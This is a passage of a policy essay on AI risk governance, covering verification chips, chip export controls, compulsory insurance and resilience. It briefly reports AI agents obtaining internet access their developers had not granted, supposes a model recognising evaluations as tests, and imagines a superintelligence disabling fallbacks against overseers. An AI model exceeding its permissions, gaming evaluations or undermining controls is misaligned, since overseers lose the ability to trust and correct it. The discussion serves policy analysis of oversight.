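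Neither side in a rivalry would trust a chip that the other side designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make its own guarantee processor, with both built into every device. The device would lock itself if the two processors gave different results, so a secret flaw in one would not be enough to cheat. The sides could also design a processor together and explain every choice, which would make a flaw harder to hide. The two sides would still need an enclosure that both trust, and physical defences are harder to verify than software.

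Inspectors would also have to watch production. If they closely examined one finished chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip if there were 1,000, but less than a 10 percent chance if there were only 100. Aarne and Petrie expect that secretly developing a powerful model would take a large number of altered chips, so inspectors would have a fair chance of catching it. But someone trying to copy a finished model out of the system may need only one altered chip.

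Special chips also cannot detect work done on ordinary chips. A state could build a secret factory or stockpile chips made before the agreement. Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep a register of factories, powerful chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for any that are unregistered. Small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain. They think an agreement could still govern the most powerful models, though this computing power would become a bigger problem if developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

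If these obstacles can be overcome, verification would reduce the first link's incentive to accept risk, because a developer could slow down without fearing that its rivals had secretly carried on. It would do less for the evaluation link, because a chip might prove that a developer ran 3,000 tests but cannot prove that the tests were good or that the model did not recognise them as tests.

### American chip controls and China's export rules

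Governments already use cruder limits on chip supply. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American-led controls also block China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. These controls act on the second link, access to capability. They restrict careful and reckless Chinese developers alike, but not American ones.

A shortage of computing power causes a delay that one can roughly calculate. If a developer has only a kth of its rival's computing power, and the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches that ability about

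ln k / ln r

years later, if everything else is equal. With a tenth of the computing power, the delay is about two years if r is 3 and 15 months if r is 6. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only about four to seven months behind. With the same values of r, a shortfall of between 1.4 and 2.8 times would explain a delay of that length. Either Chinese developers are less short of computing power than the controls intend, or they make up for it with better methods, published research and distillation. The controls may still limit how many experiments they can run and how many copies of a model they can operate.

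Chip controls also affect the race between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* models the leader's safety level as its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A larger lead therefore allows more caution, but if controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

A government can restrict a model much more precisely when its developer still controls it. When the US government temporarily restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

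China is preparing to restrict its own technology exports. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. China would ban 14 of the 40 outright and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The bans would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The rules are still a draft, but exporters already have to register these technologies before sending them abroad, which ChinaTalk calls unprecedented for a draft.

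The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's draft rules would require licences to export the core technology of models trained on sensitive data that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Running such a model abroad would count as an export. Parameter counts are a rough measure of danger, since a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one.

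The rules contain generous exceptions for open-weight models. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls and that exports involving open-source development could receive automatic licences. The controls would therefore not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. How strictly officials treat the publication of a new model may matter more than the thresholds.

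Export rules limit who else gets a dangerous model, but a Chinese developer could still deploy the same model at home without adequate tests. China's planned safety standards could address that. Ding and Anderson report that the country's top economic planner was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines in early November and wants developers to build in security measures during development. The standards' effect will depend on which tests the government requires and whether it applies them to its own projects. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber skills as strategic assets. If so, the government may be more interested in keeping these skills for itself than in limiting them.

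### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause, but only up to the value of their assets. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay the damages a court might order.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million, because it would go bankrupt long before paying for all the damage. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected damage each year but save the company only $250 million, so a company that cares only about money would not buy it.

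Compulsory insurance could change this. If the company had to insure itself for $500 billion, the safeguard would cut a premium that matched the risk from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion, and so would pay for itself. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company, set conditions and refuse cover to a reckless developer, which in some cases would stop a deployment.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers have sometimes made their customers safer and sometimes not. Some insurers audited companies, spread good practices and paid for safety research. Others set premiums too low to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance. Insurance can also make companies less safe, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to take care. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes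 whose victims are not the company's customers, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

He therefore proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which insurers typically exclude. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then share the cost of its rivals' accidents, giving it a reason to want those rivals inspected. A developer could not satisfy the requirement by creating its own private insurer, since that would only move its own money between accounts. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the paper.

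Insurers have little data from which to calculate a premium for an ASI, and one might guess 0.1 percent when the true risk is 10 percent. Trout points to insurers that price other rare disasters, including nuclear accidents. Under the American Price–Anderson Act, nuclear plant operators must carry insurance and share any accident costs above that coverage. But few insurers could pay a claim of half a trillion dollars, and the developer would still be judgment-proof for damages above the policy's limit.

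Compulsory insurance would also not cover government projects, developers abroad or small companies that alter published models. The new state laws do little to help victims. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the RAISE Act does not let private citizens sue under it, so they would have to rely on other laws.

### Resilience and its limits

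Unlike these measures, defences at hospitals, banks and power companies can work even if nobody knows who built the dangerous model. They act on the sixth link by limiting how far a malfunction spreads. But they depend on the operators, and an operator that cannot afford repairs or spare equipment remains exposed.

Early access helps operators prepare. Anthropic released Mythos early to selected defenders, and Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. The companies that received Mythos early disclosed more flaws than others did, but the benefit depends on how fast people install the repairs. Suppose defenders have a four-month head start. If operators repair half of the remaining office computers each month, only about 6 percent are still exposed at the end. Among control systems that can stop for maintenance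 only once a year, about two thirds are still exposed. Manual fallbacks matter most for these systems, because staff who can run the equipment by hand do not have to wait for a repair.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, make the broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take years to adopt a powerful technology. They argue that restrictions on access to capable models are hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and that they concentrate power in a few companies. Such restrictions could also make society more fragile, since many people would depend on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences where an attack or accident does its damage, and into institutions that can recover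 from shocks nobody predicted.

Part of their case is supported by how quickly models spread. Open-weight models reach a given level only months after closed ones, and a law cannot recall the copies. Many resilience measures are also worth having regardless of one's views on ASI. For example, a water company with a manual switch is better prepared for storms, human hackers and software errors, as well as faulty AI agents.

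Resilience is harder to rely on against an ASI. People usually become resilient by suffering failures and learning from them, which requires survivable failures and time to adapt. Unlike a storm, an ASI pursuing its own goal might anticipate how repair crews will respond and disable the fallbacks first. Even a defence that stops 95 percent of serious malfunctions has a 64 percent chance of letting through at least one of 20, assuming each is independent. Society can tolerate that risk if the result is a two-day blackout, but not if the damage is permanent.

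Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this argument assumes too much about what an AI system could do. They distinguish intelligence from power and expect people to limit the power they give to AI through ordinary measures such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this reply somewhat, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents obtained internet access that the companies had not meant to give them. The break-ins do not refute it, since the damage was limited and the companies could repair it.

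Resilience and restriction are also less opposed than the debate suggests. Early access helps defenders only if the developer keeps the model from everyone else for a while. A rule that delayed the release of dangerous models by six months would give a hospital more time to install fixes, which would make it safer when a less careful developer caught up.
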